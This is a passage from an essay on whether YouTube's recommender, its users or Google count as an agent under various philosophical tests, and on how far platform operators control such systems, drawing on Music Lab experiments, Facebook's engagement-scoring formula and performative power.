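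False news is a possible example, and the draft raises the question of whether it could result from these machines having their own goals. The answer depends on what would happen if people began to click on accurate stories more than on false ones. A system that pursued clicks would soon show mostly accurate stories, which would mean that the false ones had only been a side effect. If it kept spreading false stories and lost clicks by doing so, one would have to look for another goal. Most of the worrying effects attributed to recommenders seem more likely to be side effects, although that makes them no less harmful.

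Some philosophers would deny that the system has a goal of its own, even if it pursues its target perfectly. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, distinguishes the extrinsic purpose of a knife, which comes from its maker or user, from the intrinsic purposes of living things, which direct themselves towards their own growth and survival. He argues that the cyberneticists blurred this distinction, and that a goal must originate in an agent to whom one can ascribe it. The comparison with the eel doesn't refute this argument, because no outside designer gave the eel its destination. On his view, viewing time is the operator's goal, and the recommender, like the knife, is a tool for achieving it.

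The knife comparison leaves out how much the recommender chooses. A cook guides every cut, but nobody at YouTube decides which video will keep Dana watching. Cristianini and colleagues can fairly say that the system chooses how to pursue its goal. Their evidence doesn't show that the system chose the goal itself, but their definition of autonomy doesn't require that.

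## Stricter tests of agency, and which system passes them

The definitions that count YouTube as an intelligent agent also count a thermostat as one, so meeting them doesn't tell us much. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed stricter tests. At YouTube, there are three candidates for the agent: the recommender software alone, the software together with its users, and Google, the company that operates it. The argument of Cristianini and colleagues is about the software together with its users, which does worst on these tests.

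### Predicting from beliefs and goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested that whether something is an agent depends on whether it helps to treat it as one. He distinguished three "stances" we can take to predict what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we use the laws of physics, as we do with a falling stone. In the design stance, we rely on how a thing's maker meant it to work, so we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven because someone set it for seven. In the intentional stance, we assume that the thing has beliefs and desires and does what makes sense given them. Most people take this stance when they play against a chess program, expecting it to take an undefended queen although they have never seen its code.

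Dennett, as quoted in List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, counts as an agent anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this last way. "Voluminously" helps to exclude the marble in a bowl, because assuming that it wants to be low down lets us predict only one thing about it, whereas assuming that a chess player wants to win lets us predict thousands of different moves.

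The recommender software does fairly well. Suppose Dana, who used to watch bicycle videos, has a baby and looks up how to get babies to sleep. If we assume that the software wants long viewing times and now believes Dana is a new parent, we would predict that her home page will fill up with videos for parents, and we would probably be right.

Treating software as an agent is a useful shortcut for predicting what it will do, but the design stance sometimes gives a better prediction. Someone who wanted as many clicks as possible would give a new video another chance after an unlucky start, but software that always shows the video with the better record drops it immediately. An engineer who knows the design will expect this, but someone reasoning from beliefs and goals may not, and only the design explains the error.

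Treating the software and its users as one agent makes the forecasts worse. If that agent wanted as much viewing time as possible, we would expect the users to watch all night, but they go to bed. Defenders of the wider agent could reply that bedtime only limits what the system can do, just as tired legs limit a runner who wants to win. But to predict when viewers will leave and what they will search for, we have to know what each of them wants. The shared goal doesn't help us predict anything that we couldn't already predict from the software's own goal.

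One can measure whether attributing a shared goal to a group helps predict its behaviour. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Citizens benefit from some pollution in their own country but suffer from the world total, and each country votes on how much to pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated the new result by modelling every citizen as a separate player. They then tried to predict the same result from a much simpler model, in which each country is a single agent with its own preferences.

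The simple model's accuracy depended on the voting rule. With median voting, its errors were 88.6% smaller than those of a baseline that assumed nothing would change. With a rule related to the second-price auction, they were 95.0% smaller. But when a randomly chosen citizen decided for everyone, the simple model did 9.3% worse than the baseline. Some of that error is unavoidable, because nobody can predict which citizen will be chosen. The kind of citizen was the same in each case, so whether a crowd behaves like one agent can depend on how the rules combine its members' wishes.

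Jørgensen and colleagues meant this as a proof of concept and didn't study a platform. The same method would work for one, at least in a simulation. Researchers could change what viewers like, then check whether a model that gives the software and its users a single goal predicts the new viewing figures about as well as a model that treats them separately. Until someone does that, there is little reason to expect the single-goal model to do as well.

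Economists have long taken the intentional stance toward companies, routinely modeling them as agents that want profit. List remarks that such a firm may fit the economists' picture of a self-interested, rational agent better than any human does. Suppose a government heavily taxes online advertising. If Google wants profit, it will probably push paid subscriptions harder, which nobody could have predicted from the recommender's weights or the viewers' tastes.

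### Forming a consistent view

List thinks that being predictable as an agent is only evidence of being one. In his view, an agent must actually have states that represent how things are and states that represent how it would like them to be, and be able to act on both. For example, someone who wants tea and believes there is some in the kitchen goes to the kitchen. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit argued in their book *Group Agency* (2011) that an organised group can meet these conditions too.

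List argues for taking such groups seriously much as one would argue for believing in gravity. If our best explanations of how something behaves must refer to a property, we have a provisional reason to think that it has that property. To explain what firms and states do, we seem to need to attribute goals to the firm or state itself. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment don't have a shared goal in this sense, and inventing one would explain nothing. Even workers on strike don't form a group agent just by acting together.

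A group agent needs a procedure that turns its members' views into a view of its own, and majority voting, the obvious choice, can fail. Suppose three directors of a video company have to decide whether the next video should start automatically for children. They agree to introduce this feature if and only if it is both safe and profitable.

| | Is it safe? | Is it profitable? | Introduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
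| Hanna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Igor | Yes | No | No |
| Jun | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The board's majority positions are inconsistent even though each director's own views are consistent. By two votes to one, the board holds that the feature is safe, that it is profitable, and that the company should not introduce it. A board that made all its decisions this way couldn't follow a policy, because its conclusions wouldn't fit its reasons.

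The directors could vote only on safety and profit, and let the decision follow from those two votes. The company would then introduce the feature, although two of its three directors are against it. If the feature must also be legal, the company could introduce it even when all three directors oppose it. This happens if each director thinks a different condition fails, because each condition still passes by two votes to one.

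List cites mathematical results that generalise this. A rational group's view on a question can't, in general, depend only on its members' views on that question. It may also have to depend on their views on other questions, and the group can end up with a view that none of them holds. This is probably the best support in the literature for the idea that a whole can have aims of its own, although it concerns boards and courts more than video sites.

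The recommender software roughly meets List's three conditions. Its predictions of what people will watch work like beliefs, its scoring weights work like desires, and it acts by showing videos. However, its "beliefs" may not always be consistent. The chance that Dana both clicks on a video and saves it can't be higher than the chance that she saves it, but software that estimates the two separately could put the first at 12% and the second at 10%. It would correct this only if its training or its engineers made it. List counts sophisticated AI systems as agents, but he thinks some of the weaker ones are better described as advanced tools, and a recommender could belong to either group.

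List's account leaves some room for treating the software and its users together as an agent. A platform combines many people's choices, much as a voting procedure does, and he expects new technology to blur the line between electronic and social agents. He also accepts that people can contribute to what a group agent does without knowing it, so the fact that most viewers don't know they are sorting videos for others doesn't rule out this kind of agency.

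It is hard, though, to find an attitude that belongs to the whole and not just to the software. When the board decides to introduce the feature, Igor and Jun hear about the decision and help carry it out. The prediction that Dana will watch 80% of a video on wheel building, by contrast, is a number in the software that other viewers neither know nor act on. Similarly, a polling company combines the answers of thousands of people into an estimate, but those people don't become part of the company.

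Google easily meets List's conditions. It has reports on how things stand, plans for how they should be, and staff who carry out the plans. Its staff may disagree bitterly about the company's direction, but List doesn't think this counts against its agency, as long as nobody can explain what the company does without treating it as an agent.

### Staying in existence

*Defining Agency*, a 2009 paper by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, starts from biology and treats a bacterium as a model agent, even though it can't form a plan. The paper sets three conditions. An agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings, without relying on an observer to draw the line. It must be an active source of its interactions with its environment. And it must act according to its own norms, so that it can succeed or fail by them.

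Their examples show why they require all three conditions. Gas in a container has no boundary except the container. A kitten warmed by its mother gets what it needs, but the mother does the warming. Parkinson's tremors come from the person's own body but don't serve any norm. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions, because it builds and repairs itself, moves itself, and would die if it went the wrong way. It can fail to find food, unlike a planet, which can't fail to follow the laws of physics.

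Barandiaran and colleagues then give a definition that doesn't mention life. The agent is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the rest. The environment is whatever affects the network and is affected by it without being part of it. The norms follow from what the network needs to keep going, and the agent must adjust its interactions with the environment in ways that help meet those needs.

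YouTube's software fails this test. It doesn't build or repair the computers it runs on, and it doesn't need the long viewing times that engineers chose as its target. If they told it to minimize viewing times instead, it would do so equally well, even as the site lost all its visitors.

The software together with its users comes closer. Cristianini and colleagues observe that a recommender has to perform well to keep drawing people in, so the system "approaches the condition of an autopoietic process", one that continually produces itself. Good recommendations attract viewers, whose choices keep the recommendations good. Viewing on YouTube would stop without the software, and the software's predictions would become outdated without that viewing, although people could live well without YouTube.

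But the software also depends on engineers, whose salaries depend on advertisers, who pay because people watch. These processes all depend on one another, so they belong in the self-maintaining system by the same criterion as the viewers. The system would then contain a good part of Google and its customers. The electricity grid would stay outside, because it would keep running without YouTube.

The norms are another problem. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that a component that regulates by a fixed norm, whatever state the whole system is in, acts on that system like an outside constraint. A training target is a norm of this kind. If maximizing viewing time began to drive people away from the site permanently, software trained on this week's viewing could keep maximizing it. People at Google would have to notice the decline and change the target.

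Google itself probably passes. It pays its staff out of the revenue they bring in, replaces those who leave, and would eventually go bankrupt if it stopped covering its costs. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for agents made of social habits, not just of chemical reactions. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, argues more directly that groups, and combinations of a person and a device, can meet the three conditions without being alive, though only because they have living members. Still, a company's norms may not be entirely its own, since shareholders and lawmakers set many of them.

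Tomczyk's argument could in principle also support counting the software and its users together as an agent, because the users are alive. But viewers need food and sleep to survive, and the norms that come from those needs don't make viewing time a norm for the whole system. At two in the morning, the need for sleep conflicts with more viewing.

### Changing what an action does

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose an experimental test of agency. They define an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe reduces the flow of water, just as a valve does, but it isn't an agent by this definition because it wouldn't act differently if the pipe were wider.

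The paper's main example is a mouse that chooses between two squares, one of which contains cheese. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chooses only 75% of the time and otherwise slides to the other. Its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it chooses right and 0.30 if it chooses left. Suppose someone then usually puts the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this. If it switches to the left, it was choosing right *because* that led to cheese.

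A thermostat doesn't pass, because it doesn't respond to a change in what its own switch does. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still turns the cooler on whenever the room is cold, which makes the room colder. It does respond to the temperature, which is enough for Cristianini and colleagues. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, and they think that simple devices often owe much of their apparent purpose to the process that created them.

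The same experiment works on the invented site with the bicycle and sourdough videos, where the recommender picks the right one 80% of the time. One night, someone accidentally swaps the two files, so that choosing "bicycle" plays the sourdough video and the other way round. The table shows the average number of minutes people watch:

| | Cyclists | Bakers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | 6.8 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
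| After the swap, without retraining | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| After the swap, with retraining | 6.8 | 5.2 | 6.0 |

Without retraining, the recommender keeps choosing "bicycle" for cyclists because its learned numbers no longer reflect how long they watch, and viewing time halves. With retraining, the software still picks the less likely video a fifth of the time, so it has new records for both videos. These show that cyclists now stay longer when it chooses "sourdough". After a while it switches, and viewing time recovers.

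So the recommender passes only together with its training process. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction for software trained by reinforcement learning: the training process usually counts as an agent, but the finished program, whose parameters no longer change, usually doesn't. The distinction matters less on a streaming service that retrains its model every day, because the training never really stops.

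A further experiment separates what a system pursues for its own sake from what it pursues as a means. Suppose advertisers start paying Google a fixed fee, however long people watch. The software would keep pursuing viewing time, because its target hasn't changed. Google would probably reconsider that target, since longer viewing would no longer bring in more money. Viewing time is therefore the software's goal itself, but mostly a means to revenue for Google. This means Google passes the causal test in its own right. Its response resembles that of a firm that changes its prices when it learns that its customers have become more sensitive to price.

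The test also applies to the dispute over whether recommenders manipulate their users. Everitt and others had proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for actual clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing what people think. Kenton and colleagues point out that this may not work if the model was trained on past clicks, because it has then probably learned how people change after they see certain items. If people had changed differently, the predicted clicks would differ and so would the recommendations. By the causal test, such a recommender is still influencing its users in a goal-directed way.

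When Kenton and colleagues apply their method to several decisions, they assign those that serve the same goal to the same agent. Dana picks a video because she wants her brakes to stop squeaking, while the software picks videos to increase viewing time. The method would therefore find one agent in the software and a separate one in each viewer. It would also merge a person and a helpful robot into one agent if they shared a goal, which Kenton and colleagues regard as a mistake.

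Separate goals don't always rule out a single agent, either. Some learning programs combine a "critic", which only tries to predict rewards accurately, with an "actor", which chooses whatever the critic rates most highly. Neither part aims to get rewards, but Jørgensen and colleagues proved, for a simple version with one decision, that the two together behave like a single agent that does. YouTube's software may also have a goal that neither of its parts has, since one model predicts how people will respond and a second component acts on the predictions. But the proof relies on an actor that always follows the critic, and viewers ignore most of what a recommender offers them.

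Kenton and colleagues' model of the mouse includes additional variables for the rules behind each event, such as how slippery the ice is. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that their causal test finds an agent in the model with these variables but not in the model without them, although the two are essentially the same. It also prefers a graded measure to a yes-or-no verdict. That seems reasonable for recommenders, since some retrain every day and others much less often.

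### Does it depend on who is looking?

Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on which variables someone includes in the model. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, go further. They start from a version of Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions, split into four, and argue that each one depends on a choice by the observer:

- *The boundary.* The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person feeling their way with a stick, which can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Similarly, one can draw the line around a whole neural network or only around its last few layers.
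- *The source of the action.* With one choice of variables, a causal model can contain an agent, and with another choice, it may not.
- *The goal.* A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal "set the room to 20 degrees" perfectly. One needs some further principle to dismiss such goals.
- *Adaptation.* A program that always does the same thing in the same situation is adaptive if any change in what it does counts, and fixed if only a change in its rules counts.

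Abel and colleagues conclude that nobody can say whether something is an agent without first choosing a frame, which is a set of decisions on these four points. In the example of the swapped videos, the recommender can correctly be described as a fixed program that keeps making the same mistake if the frame covers a single evening, or as a system that changes its choices in response to the swap if the frame covers a month.

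Abel and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. A train's speed also depends on the frame of reference, but once we choose to measure it from the platform, there is only one right answer. Similarly, an observer can choose to consider the recommender and its training over a month, but that choice doesn't determine how the experiment with the swapped files comes out. Some frames are also better than others for a given purpose. They mention predictive power as a possible way to choose between frames, but leave open how to make this precise. Their argument is philosophical, without a formal definition of a frame or a proof.

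If this is even roughly right, we should ask what we gain or lose by counting users as part of the agent at YouTube, not whether they *really* are part of it.

### Are the users parts or surroundings?

The main reason for counting them in is that the intelligence seems to lie in the interaction of all the components, rather than in the algorithm or the participants, as Cristianini and colleagues argue. They compare YouTube to an ant colony and a brain, which also have nobody in charge. Just as no ant knows how to run a colony, no viewer knows which videos a million strangers would enjoy, and the software couldn't learn this without the viewers.

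This resembles the "systems reply" to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room argument. In 1980 Searle imagined himself alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, and he uses the rulebook to work out which symbols to pass back. His answers are so good that the people outside think he speaks Chinese, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that following a program isn't enough for understanding. According to the systems reply, the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rulebook and notes. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

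Cristianini and colleagues claim only that the system behaves intelligently, so Searle's argument doesn't refute them. His room, too, behaves as if it knew Chinese. The systems reply supports them insofar as it holds that a whole can do things none of its parts can do alone. But the reply doesn't help to decide where the whole ends. Nobody who accepts it thinks that the people outside the room, who write the questions, are part of what understands Chinese.

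When Dana opens YouTube and gets a list of videos, she is like someone outside the room who passes in a question and receives an answer. But when her viewing record helps choose videos for Emil, she is more like someone who helped write the rulebook. A rulebook's author doesn't have to be in the room when someone uses it, and Dana's old record can still affect what Emil sees even if she never visits YouTube again. It therefore seems more accurate to say that her record is part of the system than that she is.

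Learning from something, even all the time, doesn't make it part of the learner. A mouse learns where the cheese is from the cheese, which isn't part of the mouse. Similarly, the software needs a constant supply of fresh choices, because old records go out of date and people have to try the new videos, but that doesn't make those people part of the software.

The case for including participants is much stronger in the ESP game, where pairs of strangers label pictures. If all its players logged off, the game couldn't label any new pictures, because the players do the labelling. If everyone except Dana logged off YouTube, the software could still pick videos for her from last week's records, though its choices would slowly get worse without new data from other viewers.

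One can also explain the interaction between people and software without treating them as a single agent. Engen, Pickering and Walland (2016), in *Machine Agency in Human-Machine Networks; Impacts and Trust Implications*, describe people and machines as separate actors in a network that together produce effects neither could produce alone. In their view, the machines can influence others and act on behalf of people, but have no intentions beyond those of their designers. On this description, software and its viewers together cause a craze for a video, just as drivers together cause a traffic jam, and we can explain both without supposing that the group has goals of its own.

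The software helps shape what its users like and whom they follow, so calling them its surroundings can misleadingly suggest that they are unaffected by it. An engineer who forgets this influence will misjudge what a change to the software does. But organisms change their surroundings too. Beavers build the ponds they live in, and we can study how a beaver and its pond affect each other without calling them one animal.

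### Companies as artificial agents

Some writers think companies are artificial agents that people have lived among for centuries. In a 2017 talk, the science-fiction writer Charles Stross described corporations as old, slow AIs. He argued that making money is as vital to a company as breathing is to us, whatever the company's final aim. This need is close to what Barandiaran and colleagues mean by a norm that comes from the conditions of survival. The political theorist David Runciman argued in *The Handover* (2023) that states and corporations are artificial agents made of people, and that we handed many decisions over to them long before computers existed.

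List makes a similar point more formally, regarding group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence in which the "hardware" is social instead of electronic. The idea has become common enough that the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI mentions it as a starting point in its description of a workshop, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*.

Stross and Runciman's view fits the four tests better than the claim about the software and its users. A company has procedures for reaching a view, people whose job is to act on it, and accounts that show whether the company is surviving. It can also notice when a target no longer serves its purpose and replace that target. A recommender's viewers have no such shared procedures and no common position to defend.

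But knowing that Google wants revenue doesn't help predict which video Dana will see tonight. Stross's word "slow" matters here because a company may revise a recommender's target a few times a year, while the software makes an enormous number of choices every day to meet it. It is reasonable to treat the software as a limited agent inside a much more capable one, like a trader inside a bank, and the viewers need not be part of either agent.

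The table assumes that "users" means viewers and that the software has already finished its training unless it says otherwise.

| Test | Software alone | Software with its users | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance: does assuming beliefs and goals improve predictions? | Yes, as a shortcut | Probably not, beyond what the software's own goal predicts | Yes |
| Group agency: does it form consistent attitudes and act on them? | Roughly, though it may be better to call it a tool | Doubtful, since the attitudes are all in the software | Yes |
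| Self-maintenance: does it keep itself going by norms of its own? | No | Not by itself, because the loop also needs the company, which sets the target | Probably, thanks to its living members |
| Causal test: would it act differently if its actions had different effects? | Only together with its retraining | As several agents with different goals, not as one | Yes |

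## How far the operator controls the system

Cristianini and colleagues doubt that Google is in charge of YouTube's recommender, even though it can change the recommender's training target at any time. They describe systems whose collective behaviour nobody controls, "not even the designers and certainly not the participants", and ask whether it is reasonable to expect a company to stop false news on a system that it can't steer. In their conclusions they are more cautious, and leave open whether the organisation running such a system can control what it does.

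An autonomous system can still be under its operator's control. A thermostat is autonomous, but its owner controls the temperature by setting the dial to 20 degrees. An operator could in principle control a recommender in the same way, by setting the target and leaving the choice of videos to the software.

So anyone who thinks that operators have lost control needs a further premise. There are three plausible ones:

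- It is hard to predict how a rule will affect collective behaviour.
- The target that the operator can measure differs from the one it intended.
- The operator's income depends on the behaviour it would have to change.

### From rules to collective behaviour

Sociologists call the difficulty of connecting what individuals do with what happens to the whole the "micro-macro problem". An operator must find rules or incentives for individual participants that will produce a chosen collective result. Mechanism design solves this problem for auctions and some other games, but Cristianini and colleagues know of no general method.

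Predicting what a set of rules will produce is often easier than finding rules that produce a chosen result. In 1987 Craig Reynolds simulated a flock of birds by giving each one three rules: avoid collisions, match your neighbours' speed and direction, and stay close to the flock. Anyone who runs the program can see that these rules produce a realistic flock. But someone who wanted the birds to fly in a ring would have to find rules that make them do it, probably with a lot of trial and error.

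Knowing how individuals behave can even be misleading. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) gives an example from auctions. In real auctions, a lower starting price can lead to a higher final price, presumably because it attracts more bidders. Individual behaviour suggests the opposite, because when people estimate what something is worth, a number they have just seen tends to pull their estimate towards it. This happens even to estate agents who see a false asking price.

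Some collective results are unpredictable even for someone who knows the rules and the participants' tastes. Showing this requires letting the same situation play out several times, which *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) did with a website called Music Lab. Visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. The two experiments had 14,341 participants in total, most of them young Americans.

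In each experiment, a random fifth of the visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the rest at random among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each. These visitors also saw how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds had the same songs and rules, started with no downloads, and drew their visitors from the same pool.

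The eight charts differed more than they would have if a song's appeal alone decided its success. One song came first in one world and fortieth in another, according to a passage by Watts quoted in Cornell Alumni Magazine's *It's Complicated*. A few early downloads made a song look popular, so more people tried it, and some of them downloaded it too. Salganik and colleagues measured each song's appeal by the choices of visitors who saw no download counts. The most appealing songs rarely did badly and the least appealing rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. More market research couldn't have removed this uncertainty, because the worlds differed only by chance.

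The second experiment is more encouraging for operators. The first showed the songs in random order, while the second listed them by popularity, which raised the chance that a visitor would listen to the current number one from about 20% to almost 50%. Success became much more unequal. Salganik and Watts measure this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs have the same share of downloads and close to 1 if a single song has nearly all of them. It rose from about 0.34 to 0.50, and every world in the second experiment was more unequal than any world in the first. The songs' average ranks hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.93 between the two experiments.

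Salganik and Watts then repeated the second experiment with 2,930 older and more international visitors, whose tastes were different. Success was about as unequal as before, but the order of the songs changed considerably (the correlation was 0.52). The layout of the page therefore had a predictable effect on inequality, although nobody could have predicted which song would win. This finding would have been useful to an operator who wanted to spread success more widely.

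An operator can also try to choose which items become popular. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) inverted the popularity figures for songs, so that unpopular songs looked like hits, and showed the false figures to some of their 12,207 participants. For most songs the false popularity became real, but the very best songs eventually recovered, and people downloaded fewer songs overall.

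Music Lab may exaggerate the role of luck in some ways. The typical visitor listened to only one song, so good songs could easily go unnoticed. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how a better option could overtake a more popular one if enough people ignore popularity and choose what is best, because their choices give others a reason to do the same. But Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger outside the experiment, where songs also have marketing and reviews behind them. Operators of real systems have had such surprises too, for instance when YouTube Music tried to promote unfamiliar songs.

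### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

An operator can also predict quite well how a rule will change the number it measures and still get a result it didn't want. The best-documented example began in 2017, when Facebook's users were commenting, liking and resharing less. In January 2018 the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the news feed would encourage people to interact with friends and family instead of passively watching videos. He said research had found this to be better for their well-being, and that he expected people to spend less time on the site. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found from internal documents that Facebook was also motivated by the fear that people might eventually stop using the site if interaction kept declining.

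To reward "meaningful social interactions", Facebook needed a way to count them. Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that Facebook's staff put together the first version of a formula in just over a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also used experiments to estimate how likes and comments affected the number of posts people wrote later.

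Under the resulting formula, a like was worth 1 point, and a reaction emoji or a reshare without added text was worth 5. A "significant" comment, roughly one with at least five different words, was worth 30. Facebook could then multiply the total by a number that depended on how close the people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

Suppose interactions between friends count in full. A wedding photo gets 40 likes and 2 significant comments from friends, so it earns 40 × 1 + 2 × 30 = 100 points. A post insulting some group gets 5 likes, 10 angry reactions and 20 significant comments, all from strangers. It earns (5 × 1 + 10 × 5 + 20 × 30) × 0.3 = 196.5 points, nearly twice as many, even after the deduction for strangers. Before that deduction, a significant comment earns 30 points whether it is hostile or friendly.

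In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best. One BuzzFeed post about things white people say had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them arguments about race, while pieces on animals and self-care struggled. BuzzFeed depended on traffic from Facebook, so Peretti wasn't neutral. But that November a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and saw the same pattern for 13 other popular publishers and sites. A team of Facebook data scientists wrote that the company's approach had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

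Political parties complained too. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted the party's posts from 50% negative to 80% negative, and parties in Spain told Facebook that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These claims come from the parties themselves, and a party that runs a nasty campaign has a motive to blame the algorithm, but the claims are consistent with what the formula rewarded.

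By Facebook's own measures, the change was mostly a success. Hagey and Horwitz report that it slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users, though people spent less time on the platform, as Zuckerberg had predicted. But according to an internal note that Metz describes, people spent more time looking at their feeds in 2018. Both may be true, since time in the feed is only part of the time people spend on Facebook.

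The formula changed the numbers roughly as intended, but the numbers were a poor measure of whether an interaction was meaningful. A company spokeswoman told Metz that Facebook had tested three strengths of the new scale on some of its users before launch. Like the later feed experiments, these tests couldn't show how publishers and parties would change their posts once the whole site used the new formula.

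Facebook did make corrections, but slowly. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) traces the changes to the weight of reaction emojis, which had been worth five likes since 2017. The company cut this to four in 2018. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but a proposal to give different reactions different weights failed at the last minute. In 2020 Facebook cut all reactions to one and a half likes. That September it set the angry reaction to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. The data scientists then found that users were getting less misinformation and less disturbing or violent content, and were as active as before.

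Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the article's headline implies that Facebook singled out anger for a reward, when all five new reactions had the same weight. The objection is fair, since people clicked "love" about 11 billion times a week and "angry" only 429 million times, so most of the extra points went to posts that people loved. But this makes the case a better illustration of the problem, because a rule that looked harmless had a bad effect nobody intended.

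Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, and pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that a team at Facebook worked to limit the damage. Neither reply contradicts what the company's researchers had found about the posts themselves.

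### When a correction costs engagement

Facebook has sometimes made changes that reduced engagement, even though it sells its users' attention to advertisers. In late 2017, before it introduced the new formula, the company began showing fewer viral videos. Facebook (2018) told investors that its changes had cut the time people spent on the site by roughly 50 million hours a day. This was about 5% of the total, according to WGBH's *We're Spending Less Time On Facebook, And Mark Zuckerberg Says That's Great* (2018), and over the same period the number of daily users rose from 1.37 to 1.4 billion.

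The company may have accepted a loss of viewing time now to keep its users later. In an internal training video about the shift away from passive viewing, an employee said that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them.

In 2020 Facebook refused a similar tradeoff. Its software boosted posts predicted to attract comments or shares as they passed down a long chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing this boost for health and civic posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending it to other subjects. According to her memo, which Hagey and Horwitz quote, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but wouldn't launch it if there was "a material tradeoff" with meaningful social interactions. About a year and a half later, Facebook announced that it was expanding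 tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

There were other refusals, as the title of The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020) suggests. The article quotes Eli Pariser, who had spoken to Facebook officials about polarisation. He remembered a period of sincere soul-searching after 2016 that began to change after March 2018, when Facebook was in trouble over the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

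Facebook's refusal in 2020 is poor evidence that it had lost control. Its staff had a change ready, and a narrower version had worked. Zuckerberg had the power to introduce it more widely but preferred not to if engagement would suffer. Leaving a harmful effect in place to protect income is different from being unable to remove it. The difference would be smaller for a weaker company that expected to lose its users to a rival if it made its feed less exciting.

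Changing the system can also reduce activity less than the operator fears. Facebook hesitated for years to stop counting the angry reaction, then found no loss of activity when it did. Piccardi and colleagues also found no significant loss when they moved hostile posts down people's feeds on X.

### How far an operator can move people

Plenty of evidence shows that operators can change what happens on their platforms. In the first half of 2018, as Facebook shifted its feed towards friends and family, traffic fell by 53% at the local news site Topix, 46% at Breitbart, 13% at BuzzFeed and 12% at ABC News compared with the previous six months. Other changes in those months may explain some of these losses, but Facebook had warned publishers to expect them. Randomised experiments also show that changing a feed's ranking changes what people see, and sometimes whom they follow. Operators can also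 remove features, as YouTube did in 2021 when it stopped showing the public how many people had disliked a video.

Moritz Hardt, Meena Jagadeesan and Celestine Mendler-Dünner proposed a measure of this ability, which they call performative power. It is the largest average change that an operator could cause in its participants by any action open to it:

*P* = max over *f* of (1/*N*) Σ E[*d*(*z*(*u*), *z_f*(*u*))]

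The sum covers all *N* participants. *z*(*u*) is what participant *u* does now, and *z_f*(*u*) is what *u* would do if the operator took action *f*. The function *d* measures how different the two are. The formula uses the expected value, E, because people's behaviour is partly random.

Suppose a hypothetical search engine lists two bicycle shops, and swapping them would lead 25 out of every 100 people to click on a different shop. If each person whose click changes counts as 1 and everyone else counts as 0, the average change is 0.25, so the engine's performative power is at least 0.25. It may be higher, because another action, such as removing one of the shops, might change more clicks.

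Mendler-Dünner and Hardt later worked with Gabriele Carovano to measure performative power in online search. They built a browser extension that randomly rearranged volunteers' search results and recorded where they clicked, imitating changes that a search company could make. When the top result moved down one place, it lost a large share of its clicks. People could still see the result and scroll to it, so the order alone gave the search company considerable power over which websites got visitors.

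Controllability means being able to bring the system to a chosen state and keep it there. An operator who can cause a large change may still lack this control, just as a driver on an icy road can easily turn the car and still end up in a ditch. Performative power doesn't measure whether the operator will like the result. In 2018 Facebook had enough of it to cut some publishers' traffic in half, but it also got angry political posts that it hadn't sought.

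### Enough responses for the disturbances

The law of requisite variety, from cybernetics, seems to explain why an operator with billions of users can't control them all. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set it out in the 1950s. "Variety" here means the number of different states something can be in or different things it can do.

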